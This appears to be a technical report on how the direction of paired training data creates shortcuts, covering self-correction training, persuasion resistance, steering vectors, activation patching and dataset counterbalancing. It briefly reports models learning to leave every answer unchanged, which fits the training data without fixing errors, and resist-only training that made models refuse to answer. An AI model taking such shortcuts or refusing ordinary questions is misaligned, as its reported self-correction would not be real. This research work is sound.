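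A dataset can unintentionally favour certain answer positions when developers have a model write its multiple-choice questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) finds that models put the right answer in some positions far more often than in others. Llama models favoured A in two of three tasks, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended towards B, and almost every model used D too rarely.

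### From a wrong attempt to a right one

Data for teaching a model to correct itself also have a direction, from a first attempt at a problem to a second attempt that serves as the target. If every example goes from a wrong attempt to a right one, no example has a correct first answer that should be kept, and a model could fit the data by changing every answer.

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve mathematics problems and then asked it to fix any error in its solution. They fine-tuned the model on the results in two ways. STaR, an existing method, kept only the cases where the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Pair-SFT matched a wrong answer with a separate right answer to the same problem. They also tried adding pairs of two right answers to the training data for each method.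 The table shows shares of 500 test problems.

| Training data | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

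After STaR training, the model's second attempt changed a right answer to a wrong one on 19.6% of all problems, or about a third of those it had first got right. Adding right-to-right pairs to the training data cut this to 2.2% but also halved the number of wrong answers the model fixed, so the second attempt's net gain was only two problems out of 500. With Pair-SFT, the same addition produced a model whose second attempt never changed the outcome.

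The STaR result only partly fits the idea that the model learned to change every answer. The model already changed many right answers to wrong ones before fine-tuning, and Kumar and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models often made no edits at all. They attribute this to two strategies that fit the training problems equally well. A model can learn to improve its first attempt, or it can learn to make the first attempt as good as possible and then leave it unchanged. Only the first is useful on new problems, but the second is easier to learn. When they applied standard reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers instead of imitating examples, the model also learned the second strategy.

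Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning in two stages. The first rewards a right second attempt while holding the first attempt close to what the original model would have written, so the model cannot succeed just by getting better at first attempts. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second,

$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number. The model gains α for fixing a wrong answer, loses α for spoiling a right one, and gets no bonus for leaving the outcome unchanged. SCoRe scored 60.0% on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. It spoiled 1.4% of the problems and fixed 5.8%, so most of its improvement over the original model came from leaving right answers alone. Without the bonus, the gain between attempts fell from 4.4 to 2.6 points.

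Besides the shortcut, fine-tuning on such data also fails because the wrong answers in it come from the model before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model makes different mistakes. On a programming test that supplied the faulty programs, Pair-SFT repaired 59.8% of them, almost as many as SCoRe (60.6%). When each model had to correct its own programs, Pair-SFT's score fell by 1.8 points between attempts, while SCoRe's rose by 12.2.

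### Varying the first attempt

Some later datasets mix right and wrong first attempts from the start. The training set in *Contextual Drag* (2026) has 40,000 examples with a correct draft and 40,000 with an incorrect one, each followed by a check of the draft, so the model cannot tell from the word "draft" whether to keep it. *S²R* (2025) first fine-tunes the model on examples with one to four attempts, with more attempts for harder problems. The model checks every attempt, and only the last is right. Because the number of attempts varies, an attempt's number does not show whether it is right. *S²R* then applies reinforcement learning, because its authors also expect fine-tuning alone to fall short.

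The share of corrections in the training set also matters. *Advancing Mobile GUI Agents* (2025) describes a model that operates a phone and learns to recover from mistakes, for example by pressing the back button. When the training set had too many examples of recovery, the model kept pressing "back". The developers limited these examples to about 2.5% of the training set. This low share suits a task in which most steps are correct, but it is not a general rule.

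Training on more examples of self-correction may also teach a model the form of a correction without the skill. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on responses that start off topic, admit the mistake and then answer properly. As the share of such responses rose from 10% to 90%, the model stopped and tried again more often, but the share of new attempts that improved its answer stayed about the same. The paper notes that the model may also have reached a limit on what it could correct.

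*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gives more encouraging evidence about the effect of conversational role. Models were worse at correcting an error in their own answer than the same error in a user's message, but fine-tuning on examples of errors and corrections reduced this gap by 76.0%.

### When the attempt's number gives the label away

The opposite skew appears when first attempts are nearly always right. Models that reason at length before answering often continue after they have found the solution. In *ROM*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector to identify this from a model's internal states and stop the extra reasoning. They labelled everything up to the end of the first correct solution as useful and everything after it as redundant.

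The first attempt was already correct in 273 of the 284 training responses. A detector could therefore get almost all the labels right by treating every second attempt as redundant. In use, it would cut off a model that was about to correct its own mistake.

To break this link, Wang and colleagues built responses in which a wrong attempt comes first. They kept the original first attempt if it was wrong, and otherwise had another model rewrite it into a plausible solution with a different answer. They then added either one correct attempt, labelling the whole response useful, or several, labelling everything after the first correct one redundant. They also rearranged correct attempts from the same responses. As a result, a second attempt could be labelled useful or redundant, depending on whether the first was right.

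Without these additions, the detector's scores predicted whether the model was past its first attempt, with an AUROC of 0.78 (1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance) after correcting for the length of the text so far. With the additions, the AUROC fell to 0.53. On 15 responses in which the model had made a mistake and corrected it unprompted, the share cut off too early fell from 66.7% (ten responses) to 13.3% (two). On 130 responses without such a correction, the share barely changed, from 10.0% to 10.8%.

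The reversed order helped, not the larger training set. When Wang and colleagues cut the new set back to the original 568 examples, the model's responses were only 3.2% longer than with the full set. When they kept 1,336 examples but left out those with a wrong first attempt, responses were 19.4% longer. The test on natural corrections makes it less likely that the detector had merely learned to recognise the rewriting model's style, although the test used only 15 responses from one model.

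### Resisting and accepting persuasion

A conversation has a direction when the other side argues for a different answer. The model's current answer is the starting point, and the proposed answer is the target. Developers who want a model to resist misinformation may train it only on cases where the proposed answer is wrong, so that keeping the current answer is always correct in training.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tested this with trivia questions. They had two models debate each question and generated several possible replies at every turn. A reply scored a point if it was correct, plus a point for every correct answer that followed from it. They trained models to prefer the higher-scoring reply, using only cases of resisting a wrong answer, only cases of accepting a right one, or equal numbers of both.

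In half of the test questions, the model's current answer is right and the proposal is wrong, and in the other half the reverse is true. A model that always kept its answer would score 100% on the first half and 0% on the second. The table shows accuracy on each half for two sizes of Llama 3.1.

| Training | 8B, proposal wrong | 8B, proposal right | 70B, proposal wrong | 70B, proposal right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
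| None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 61.7% | 60.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training only to resist made both models much worse at accepting a right answer, and it did not make the larger one better at resisting. Results varied widely between training runs, and in some runs the model refused to answer questions at all. Training only to accept had little effect on the smaller model, which already gave in easily. Of the four conditions, balanced training gave both models their best scores on resisting wrong answers and on accepting right ones. For the third model, Mistral-7B, training only to resist gave the best score on wrong proposals (64.7%, against 53.0% for balanced training), but balanced training was well ahead overall.

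To see what the balanced 8B model relied on, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used six features to predict whether it would change its answer. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the proposed one were enough to predict 95.9% of its decisions, so it relied on how the two answers compared rather than on the roles.

Balanced training also reduced an order effect between models. When the original 70B model discussed a question with the weaker 8B model, accuracy depended on which answered first. Both gave a first answer independently, so whichever went first was also the first to respond to the other's answer. When the 70B model went first, the 8B model often persuaded it to abandon a correct answer. The less favorable order lowered accuracy by an amount equal to 82.1% of the initial difference in accuracy between the two models. With a balanced 70B model, the drop was 17.8% of the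 initial difference.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) makes the same distinction in its training data. One dataset trains models only to resist misleading arguments, while a "holistic" one also trains them to accept correct ones.

### Recognising the shortcut in test results

A high score in the training direction can be a symptom of a shortcut, but it is easily mistaken for success. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also ran two tests that reward only resistance. In one, an adversary argued for false claims, and the resist-only 70B model adopted 15.1% of them, compared with 22.7% for the balanced model. In the other, the tester replied to each answer with "I don't think so. Are you sure?" The original model's accuracy fell by 33 points after this challenge, while the resist-only model's fell by 0.4. But the resist-only model had started at 43.9%, compared with 73.1% for the original, so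 it had fewer correct answers to lose. Someone who compared the models only on false claims adopted and the drop in accuracy would have picked the resist-only model, which was the worst of the four.

The publisher could expose this shortcut with a role reversal, exchanging the names "draft" and "revision" in all 1,000 pairs. The better text stays the same, but in 900 pairs it is now called the "draft", so the rule "choose the revision" falls from 90% accuracy to 10%. A model that judges the texts by their content with 80% accuracy scores 80% both times. The publisher has to report the two scores separately, as with the two display orders. Swapping the display order would not reveal this shortcut, since it leaves the roles unchanged.

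The last symptom is that the answer stays the same when the content changes. To test for this, the publisher can enter one text as both draft and revision. Across both display orders, a model with no shortcut should choose each role about equally often, while one that follows the training data would give the revision a probability of 90%. More thorough audits remove part of the input and check whether the model can still answer.

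Matton and colleagues measure the strength of a shortcut by changing the shortcut while keeping the content fixed and recording how far the log-odds move on average. In the publisher's case, renaming a text from "draft" to "revision" would move them by about 4.4. Averaging the model's predictions under the two names also makes it usable without retraining. Suppose the content favours a text at odds of 4 to 1. The model gives that text a probability of 97% when it is called the revision and 31% when it is called the draft, which average to 64%. This is less than the 80% that the content supports, but the model now chooses the right text under either name.

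## Pairs used to steer or edit a model's internal states

Researchers also use pairs to change what a model does without retraining it. As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes them to the next layer. Comparing the activations for two matched prompts can show which part of the model's internal state makes its answers differ, and researchers can then change that part.

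Suppose two prompts ask whether the author of a story was in the wrong, and only the second adds that the user thinks so. If the aim is to make the model respond to the first prompt as if it were the second, the first is the starting prompt and the second is the target prompt. One method subtracts the activations for the starting prompt from those for the target prompt, averages the differences over many such pairs, and adds the resulting steering vector to the activations for new prompts. Another copies activations from the model's run on the target prompt into its run on the starting prompt. A third trains a small network, called an edit module, to change the activations for the starting prompt so that the model responds as it would to the target prompt.

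Papers differ in which prompt they call the "source". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the word for the prompt whose activations the researcher copies, which is the target prompt in this report's terms. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the prompt whose activations the module edits, which is the starting prompt. The arrow in the first paper's "clean → corrupt" points to the run that receives the copied activations, while the arrow in the second paper's "control → intervention" points to the behaviour that the edit should produce. Merging data from two such papers without first checking their conventions will leave some of the pairs reversed.

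### The answer letter in a steering vector

A common way to build a steering vector uses multiple-choice questions, as Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, describe. Each question x has two options, labelled "(A)" and "(B)", and one of them shows the trait that the researcher wants more of. The researcher runs the model once with the wanted answer, y₊, filled in and once with the unwanted answer, y₋, and records the activations a at the answer letter. The steering vector is the mean difference over the dataset D:

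$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_+,\,y_-)\in D} \left[a(x,y_+) - a(x,y_-)\right].$$

The two texts differ only in their last letter, so the difference in activations reflects both the trait and the letter. Suppose the trait contributes c to every difference, and having "A" instead of "B" contributes ℓ. A pair then gives c + ℓ if the wanted answer is "A" and c − ℓ if it is "B". If it is "A" in a fraction p of the pairs, the steering vector is

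$$v = p(c+\ell) + (1-p)(c-\ell) = c + (2p-1)\,\ell.$$

When "A" is the wanted answer in every pair (p = 1), the vector contains the full difference between the letters as well as the trait. Adding it then pushes the model towards "A" on every question, including those where "A" is the unwanted answer, but this would look like success on a test set where "A" is always the wanted answer. When "A" is the wanted answer in half the pairs (p = 0.5), the letter difference cancels and only the trait remains.

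Assigning the letters at random usually brings p close to 0.5 but not exactly to it. With 100 pairs, the standard deviation of 2p − 1 is 1/√100, or 0.1, which corresponds to a split of 55 to 45. The remaining tenth of the letter difference ℓ can still matter. If ℓ is five times as long as the trait c, the remainder is half as long as c. Exact counterbalancing, with "A" as the wanted answer in exactly 50 pairs, removes it. Using every question twice, once with each letter as the wanted answer, cancels the letter's effect even when that effect varies from question to question.

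### What remained after balancing

Tan and colleagues randomised the letters and split the examples equally between them. Where the options were "Yes" and "No", they balanced those words as well. They built vectors for 40 datasets on traits such as sycophancy, using chat versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. To test a vector, they added it at seven strengths λ, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how far the model's score for the wanted letter exceeded its score for the other one. They then fitted a line,

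$$m(\lambda) \approx m_0 + s\lambda,$$

and called the slope s the steerability. A positive slope means that the vector works as intended. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions, so the vector pushed the model away from the wanted answer.

The slope, s, also depended on the label of the wanted answer. Steering worked better towards "A" on a dataset about self-awareness, but better towards "B" on one about accepting correction. "Yes" was generally easier to steer towards than "No". Ordinary label bias changes m₀, the model's preference before steering, and a developer can correct for that. The same correction does not remove this bias, because it affects s.

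A vector that still contained part of ℓ would produce the same pattern, because it would raise "A" whatever "A" stood for. But the equal split should have removed ℓ, so the derivation is probably wrong to assume that the effects of the trait and the letter add. Counterbalancing the pairs is still worthwhile, but the test results should include a separate slope for each letter.

Reassigning the answer labels is a further check. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, used function vectors, a kind of steering vector built from the average output of a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Their vectors came from prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating English into Spanish. They kept the task the same but let the prompt assign the correct answer to either of two arbitrary labels.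 Let g₀ be the change that the vector causes in the model's preference for the first label over the second when the first is correct, and g₁ the same change when the second is correct. Then

$$S = \frac{g_0 - g_1}{2}, \qquad T = \frac{g_0 + g_1}{2}.$$

S is the part of the effect that follows the correct answer, and T is the part that follows a particular label regardless of what the label means. A vector that represented "correct answer" would have a positive S and a T near zero.

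S was −0.315 in Qwen and −0.250 in Llama, and T was −1.094 in Qwen and 0.225 in Llama. In Qwen, the vector therefore pushed the model towards the second label in both cases, by 1.41 when that label was wrong and by 0.78 when it was right. Without the edit, Qwen followed the assignment on 93.3% of pairs and Llama on 70.3%. S became even more negative when Shih and colleagues kept only the pairs that a model solved under both assignments. These vectors did not come from lettered pairs, so an uneven split of letters is an unlikely cause.

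### Features that the author cannot assign

An author can choose which letter goes with the wanted answer, but not which answer the model already prefers. If the model favours the wanted answer in a fraction q of the pairs, the same derivation adds (2q − 1) times the difference between a favoured answer and an unfavoured one. An author can bring q to 1/2 only by choosing different pairs.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, built two vectors by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones. They built one from 80 question pairs in which the model gave the correct answer more probability, and the other from 80 in which it gave the wrong answer more. Although both vectors ran from wrong to correct, they pointed in opposite directions when projected onto a plane. In a second experiment, they applied one fixed vector to a Gemma 3 model on questions about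 social bias and safety. It raised the correct answer more when the model already favoured that answer, and raised the wrong answer more when the model favoured the wrong one.

Questions a model gets wrong may differ from the others in ways besides the model's initial preference, so the comparison does not completely isolate the cause. But the result is a good reason to test a "correctness" vector separately on questions the model would get wrong without it.

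### Normalisation in contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction in a model's activations that separates true answers from false ones, without using labels that show which answers are correct. The method writes each question twice, once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No". It then trains a small classifier to give the two versions probabilities of being true that add up to 1 and are not both close to 0.5. A classifier that only recognised the word "Yes" would also meet both conditions.

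The method prevents this by normalising the two groups separately. It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, does the same for the "No" versions, and rescales the results. Let c now stand for the difference between a true answer and a false one, and ℓ for the difference between "Yes" and "No". Leaving out what the two versions share, the activation for a "Yes" version is (tc + ℓ)/2, where t is 1 if "Yes" is true and −1 if it is false. If "Yes" is true for a fraction p of the questions, subtracting the average leaves

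$$\frac{tc+\ell}{2} - \frac{(2p-1)c+\ell}{2} = \frac{\left[t-(2p-1)\right]c}{2}.$$

The effect of the word "Yes" has canceled out. But if "Yes" is the right answer to every question, t and 2p − 1 both equal 1, and the difference between true and false cancels out too. The dataset therefore needs some questions whose right answer is "Yes" and some whose right answer is "No", even though the method never uses the answers. The method also doesn't determine the sign of the direction, so someone still has to work out which end means "true".

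### Copying activations in both directions

Copying activations between runs, usually called activation patching, shows which parts of a model an answer depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which it completes with "Paris". A researcher studying the answer "Rome" would call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted.

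Copying clean activations into the corrupted run shows which of them are sufficient to bring back "Rome", while copying corrupted activations into the clean run shows which parts are necessary to keep it. The two tests use the same pair of prompts in opposite directions.

A small circuit shows why the results can differ. Suppose components A and B feed into C, which produces the answer. A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The table shows what happens to C when the researcher copies only A.

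| Circuit | Clean A into the corrupted run | Corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 1 AND 0 = 0: the answer does not return | 0 AND 1 = 0: the answer is lost |
| C = A OR B | 1 OR 0 = 1: the answer returns | 0 OR 1 = 1: the answer survives |

In the AND circuit, A and B are each necessary but not sufficient, so a researcher who copied only clean activations would wrongly conclude that neither plays a part. In the OR circuit, each is sufficient but not necessary, so a researcher who copied only corrupted activations would miss them.

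Real models contain rough versions of both AND and OR. One attention head may depend on the output of an earlier one, which resembles an AND. Some models also have backup heads that take over when a researcher disrupts the usual ones, which resembles an OR. According to work that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the test still detected the original head but understated its importance.

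Sufficient components are also easier to find in later layers. In their invented example, an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to produce "Prize". Copying the clean value of that neuron is enough to restore "Prize", because that value was computed from the clean values before it. This result does not show that the earlier head is irrelevant.

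Patching can only find parts of the model that respond to a difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The expected answer is Mary, the second person named. If Mary gives the milk instead, the answer becomes John, the first person named, so both the name and its position change. If the two names are swapped throughout the sentence, the answer also becomes John, but he is now the second person named. Only pairing the original sentence with this fully swapped version can find parts that track the name without also finding parts that track its position.

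### Copying only part of an activation

A list of activations usually carries several kinds of information at once, and copying the whole list moves all of them. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced, learns which part to copy. It rotates the activations into new coordinates, replaces a few of those with their values from the target prompt, and rotates the result back. If h is the list of activations and π picks out the chosen part, the edited activations are

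$$h_{\text{edited}} = \pi\, h_{\text{target}} + (I-\pi)\, h_{\text{start}},$$

where I leaves a list unchanged, so I − π picks out everything else.

Geiger and colleagues explain the rotation with a tiny network that computes whether two input values are both 1. Each of its two neurons holds a mixture of these values. Suppose a researcher starts with the input (0, 1) and wants to replace only its first value with the 1 from a target input of (1, 1). The output should then be above zero, which means "true". With the weights in the paper, copying the first neuron's value from the target gives about −0.26, which is wrong. Rotating the neurons by 20 degrees separates the two input values, and copying the first rotated coordinate gives about 0.08, which is right.

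In a larger network, the method finds the rotation by gradient descent. For each training pair, the researcher has to specify the answer the edit should produce, usually by using a simple algorithm that the network is supposed to implement. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of edits that produce the specified answer. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% on two simple reasoning tasks.

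### How a fixed direction could hide in a learned edit

Any edit module trained on pairs could take the shortcut of making the same change to the activations for every prompt. Suppose every training pair goes from a prompt without the user's opinion to one with it, and let dᵢ be the change in activations that pair i needs. The constant edit with the smallest squared error is the average of the dᵢ, and it could remove much of the training error. If every pair also appears in reverse, the needed changes are dᵢ and −dᵢ, which average to zero, so no constant edit has a smaller squared error than leaving the activations alone.

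Im and colleagues trained their edit module in both directions. Their training set has 27,766 stories about personal conflicts, each with two prompts. One prompt only asks whether the author was in the wrong, and the other adds "I think the author is in the wrong". The model wrote one response to each prompt. Each pair of prompts gave four training records, for a total of 111,064, because the module had to process both responses in both directions.

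At each token, the module changes the activations h to

$$h' = h + W^{(q)} a(h),$$

where a is an encoder that both directions share, and W<sup>(q)</sup> is an output head that depends on the direction q. One head learns to add the effect of the opinion and the other to remove it. Training brings the model's next-token probabilities for the fixed response closer to those it would have under the target prompt. In a DeepSeek model, this closed 47.8% of the gap between the two sets of probabilities. A module that learned to match the target prompt's activations closed only 20.4%, and in a Gemma model it left the probabilities further from the target than no edit at all.

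The separate heads weaken the protection that reversing the pairs would otherwise give. Each head learns from only one direction, so it could still make nearly the same change every time. Im and colleagues randomised the letters for "yes" and "no", which rules out a constant push towards one letter, but the added opinion always blames the author, so a constant push towards "wrong" could still help. Im and colleagues do not report that a module takes this shortcut, which is inferred from the arithmetic and from how models treat fixed roles elsewhere. They also give no results for a module trained in one direction only.

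The comparison with a fixed steering vector is the most direct check on whether the module's output depends on the prompt. If the full module does little better than the fixed vector, its output may not depend much on the prompt. That would not necessarily be a fault, since the user's opinion might have much the same effect on every story. The comparison should cover each direction separately.

Another control keeps the edit the same and changes what the model has to do next. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a model to read a list of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They changed this bit in the activations but left the text alone. The model then computed the next state from the changed bit 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When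 they gave it a different next move, its answer usually changed to match, which would not happen if the edit only pushed the model towards one answer.

Shih and colleagues also compared their function vectors with other directions of the same length. On a scale where 1 is the effect of copying the target prompt's activations at every remaining layer, the Llama vector scored 0.82 and none of the alternatives scored above 0.09. The Qwen vector scored 0.54, but a vector for a different task scored 0.67, so the Qwen result is weak evidence of an effect specific to its task. The Qwen vector was 77 times as long as the natural difference between the two prompts, and the Llama vector was 26 times as long. When scaled down to the natural length, both had almost no effect. A steering vector can therefore produce the target prompt's answer without putting the model in the state that the target prompt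 would. These comparisons cover one task in each model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there.

Changing which target prompt goes with which starting prompt can also help, because the starting prompt then no longer determines the edit. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, tested how this affects accuracy. Their method is similar to distributed alignment search, but it can take the expected answer from the model itself. On four-option questions, it learned which part of the activations carries the position of the right answer. Shuffling the pairings while keeping the same starting and target prompts lowered accuracy from 89.94% to 89.87% when training used the model's own answers, and from 91.40% to 90.06% when it used the correct ones.

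Drawing the target prompts from a smaller pool lowered accuracy much more than shuffling partners did, from 89.87% to 84.24%. With all 383 suitable prompts and random partners, accuracy was 90.84%. In this experiment, the variety of target prompts mattered more than the choice of partner. The experiment covered one layer of one Gemma model and did not test a fixed direction, so it shows only that shuffling partners can have little effect on accuracy.

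Muratore and Mathis also found a direction effect when they changed the answer labels without retraining. When the target prompt had digits instead of letters, copying from it moved the answer to the right position on 92.4% to 95.8% of pairs. When the starting prompt had the digits, copying worked on only 45.3% to 49.3% of pairs, although the unedited model answered 95.0% of the digit-labelled questions correctly. Testing only the first direction would have made the edit seem to work equally well with either kind of label.

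## Balancing a dataset of pairs

A dataset author can prevent many of these shortcuts before training by counterbalancing the pairs. The steps, in order, are:

1. List the features that could give the answer away without the content: display order, label and role. Record the correct answer alongside them.
2. Decide which features may carry information about that answer.
3. Assign the other features so that they do not predict it, within each topic as well as overall.
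4. Work out the correct answer again wherever a change of role or wording has altered the facts.
5. Split the data into training and test sets, keeping all versions of a pair together.
6. Audit the result with classifiers that receive only part of each prompt.

The second step takes judgement. In the supplier questions, prices, defect rates and retooling costs may carry information, while display order and labels may not. Role is harder to classify because retooling costs give the current supplier a real advantage. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a dataset that contains a judgement of this kind for each of 2,582 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differ in a person's race or gender, and a label states how the two responses should relate. Of the pairs based on HealthBench, a set of health questions, 881 are labelled "invariant", 87 "dependent"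 and 176 "agnostic".

### Eight cells for one pair of suppliers

Display order, label and role each have two settings, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, or cells, of a supplier question. The table shows the correct answer in each cell when retooling costs $50,000 and supplier Y is cheaper by either $80,000 or $30,000.

| Cell | Listed first | Has label "A" | Current supplier | Answer if Y is 80,000 cheaper | Answer if Y is 30,000 cheaper |
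|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | X | B (Y) | A (X) |
| 2 | X | X | Y | B (Y) | B (Y) |
| 3 | X | Y | X | A (Y) | B (X) |
| 4 | X | Y | Y | A (Y) | A (Y) |
| 5 | Y | X | X | B (Y) | A (X) |
| 6 | Y | X | Y | B (Y) | B (Y) |
| 7 | Y | Y | X | A (Y) | B (X) |
| 8 | Y | Y | Y | A (Y) | A (Y) |

With the larger saving, the correct supplier comes first in four of the eight cells, has the label "A" in four and is the current supplier in four, so none of the three features predicts the answer. With the smaller saving, order and label are still balanced, but the current supplier is correct in all eight cells. Crossing the three features therefore does not prevent a model from using the rule "keep the current supplier" to get these cells right.

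The author has to balance "keep" and "switch" answers by choosing which questions to include. A set of 1,000 questions could have 500 in which the firm should switch, 250 in which the saving is too small, and 250 in which the firm already has the cheaper supplier. A model that ignored retooling costs and always chose the cheaper supplier would score 75% on this set, so the author should report the score on the 250 small-saving questions separately.

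A training set does not need all eight versions of every pair. The author can shuffle the pairs and assign them to the eight cells in turn, so that 1,000 pairs give 125 per cell. Ideally, the author does this separately for each topic, and within each topic separately for the "keep" and "switch" questions. If a pair makes sense in only one role, the author can still rotate it through the four combinations of order and label.

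Cells 1, 4, 6 and 7 are a good choice of four for comparing a model's answers to different versions of the same pair, because each setting appears twice and each combination of two settings appears once. However, in these cells X comes first exactly when the current supplier has the label "A", so the test cannot separate the effects of these two conditions on how often the model chooses X. In cells 2, 3, 5 and 8, X comes first exactly when the current supplier has the label "B". Using the first four cells for half of the pairs and the other four for the rest cancels the link on average.

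*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) uses a smaller crossed design. It asks two questions in both orders and, for two of its sets, uses both assignments of the answers to "A" and "B". Before combining the results, it converts each letter back into the answer it stood for. It also keeps separate results for each assignment, which would show any remaining label bias.

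### Methods and their costs

Authors can balance a set in several ways, and most datasets need more than one of them.

| Method | What it balances | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Order and labels, on average | Small groups can remain uneven |
| Exact counterbalancing | Every feature the author lists, exactly | The author must know topics and answers in advance |
| Duplicating each pair with a swap | Order within each pair | Twice as many prompts, with no new content |
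| Role reversal | Roles within each pair | New correct answers, and some reversals are false |
| Mirrored instances | The items' wording | Someone has to write a new question for each pair |
| Cyclic rotation of k options | The position of each option | Each option mostly keeps the same neighbours |

Random assignment takes almost no effort and tends to even out even features the author never thought of. But it can leave small groups uneven, as with the answer letters in steering vectors. In a topic with only 40 pairs, a split of 24 to 16 or worse occurs about a quarter of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) randomises the display order and replaces "A" and "B" with random identifiers, which also avoids prompts that look odd because "B" comes before "A".

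Including each pair in both orders balances the order exactly and lets training reward a model for choosing the same item both times. Rotating pairs through the cells balances the order overall with half as many prompts, so for ordinary fine-tuning, adding new pairs is usually better than repeating existing ones.

Swapping the two texts in a pair can make the original answer wrong. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). "A dog is running outside" entails "An animal is outside", but the reverse is neutral. Wang, Sun and Xing (2018), in *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?*, point out that a contradiction always stays a contradiction after the swap, while entailment generally does not stay entailment. Neutral pairs usually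 stay neutral, but a pair with the animal sentence as premise and the dog sentence as hypothesis changes from neutral to entailment.

One study reversed the test pairs for six models and scored the answers against the original labels. KIM's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 9.5% on entailment pairs, as it should, and from 84.5% to 79.6% on contradictions. ADV's accuracy on entailment pairs went from 85.4% to 86.0%, so it was still answering "entailment" to most of them after the reversal. A developer who kept the old labels would have counted this as consistency.

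For a question with k options, cyclic rotation moves the first option to the end and repeats this until every option has been in every position. This takes k prompts, whereas using every possible order would take 24 for four options and over 3.6 million for ten. But in the orders 1-2-3-4, 2-3-4-1, 3-4-1-2 and 4-1-2-3, option 2 comes directly after option 1 three times out of four. *MM-SystemOneBias* avoids this by using four orders in which each option directly follows every other option exactly once. A training set needs only one order per question, as long as the correct answer takes each position equally often.

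### Balanced COPA

Rearranging a prompt cannot help if correct answers tend to contain certain words. A mirrored instance addresses this by keeping both items and changing the rest of the question so that the wrong item becomes the right one. In the supplier example, lowering the retooling cost from $50,000 to $20,000 makes a $30,000 saving worth taking, so the firm should switch to Y instead of keeping X.

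*When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues, 2019) balances COPA, a test of causal reasoning with 500 training and 500 test questions, with mirrored questions. One original question asks why a stain came out of a shirt, and the alternatives are "I bleached the shirt" (correct) and "I patched the shirt". The mirrored version asks why the shirt no longer had a hole, so "I patched the shirt" is correct.

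The alternatives in the original COPA questions contained clues to the correct answer. Kavumba and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the alternatives alone, without the situation they were meant to explain, and it still chose correctly 59.6% of the time. The word "a" appeared in only one alternative in 21.2% of the training questions, and in 57.5% of those it was in the correct one. Balanced COPA adds a mirrored version of every training question, so each alternative is correct once and wrong once, and no word in the alternatives can predict the answer.

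Five fluent English speakers wrote the 500 new premises, with instructions to stay close to the original in wording, length and style, and to avoid words that appeared in the alternatives. The resulting questions were slightly harder for people. The majority vote of three crowdworkers was right on all 100 original questions they tried, and on 97% of a sample from the balanced set. Agreement between workers fell from 0.97 to 0.80, where 1 is complete agreement. In one difficult case, "I received a package" had become "I received someone's package", and choosing the right answer depended on noticing the change.

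The table shows accuracy on the original test set, averaged over three training runs. The questions with cues are the 190 that RoBERTa had answered correctly from the alternatives alone in all three runs.

| Model | Training set | All questions | With cues | Without cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original (500) | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT | Balanced (1,000) | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| BERT | Half of balanced (500) | 74.3% | 76.8% | 72.8% |
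| RoBERTa | Original (500) | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced (1,000) | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |
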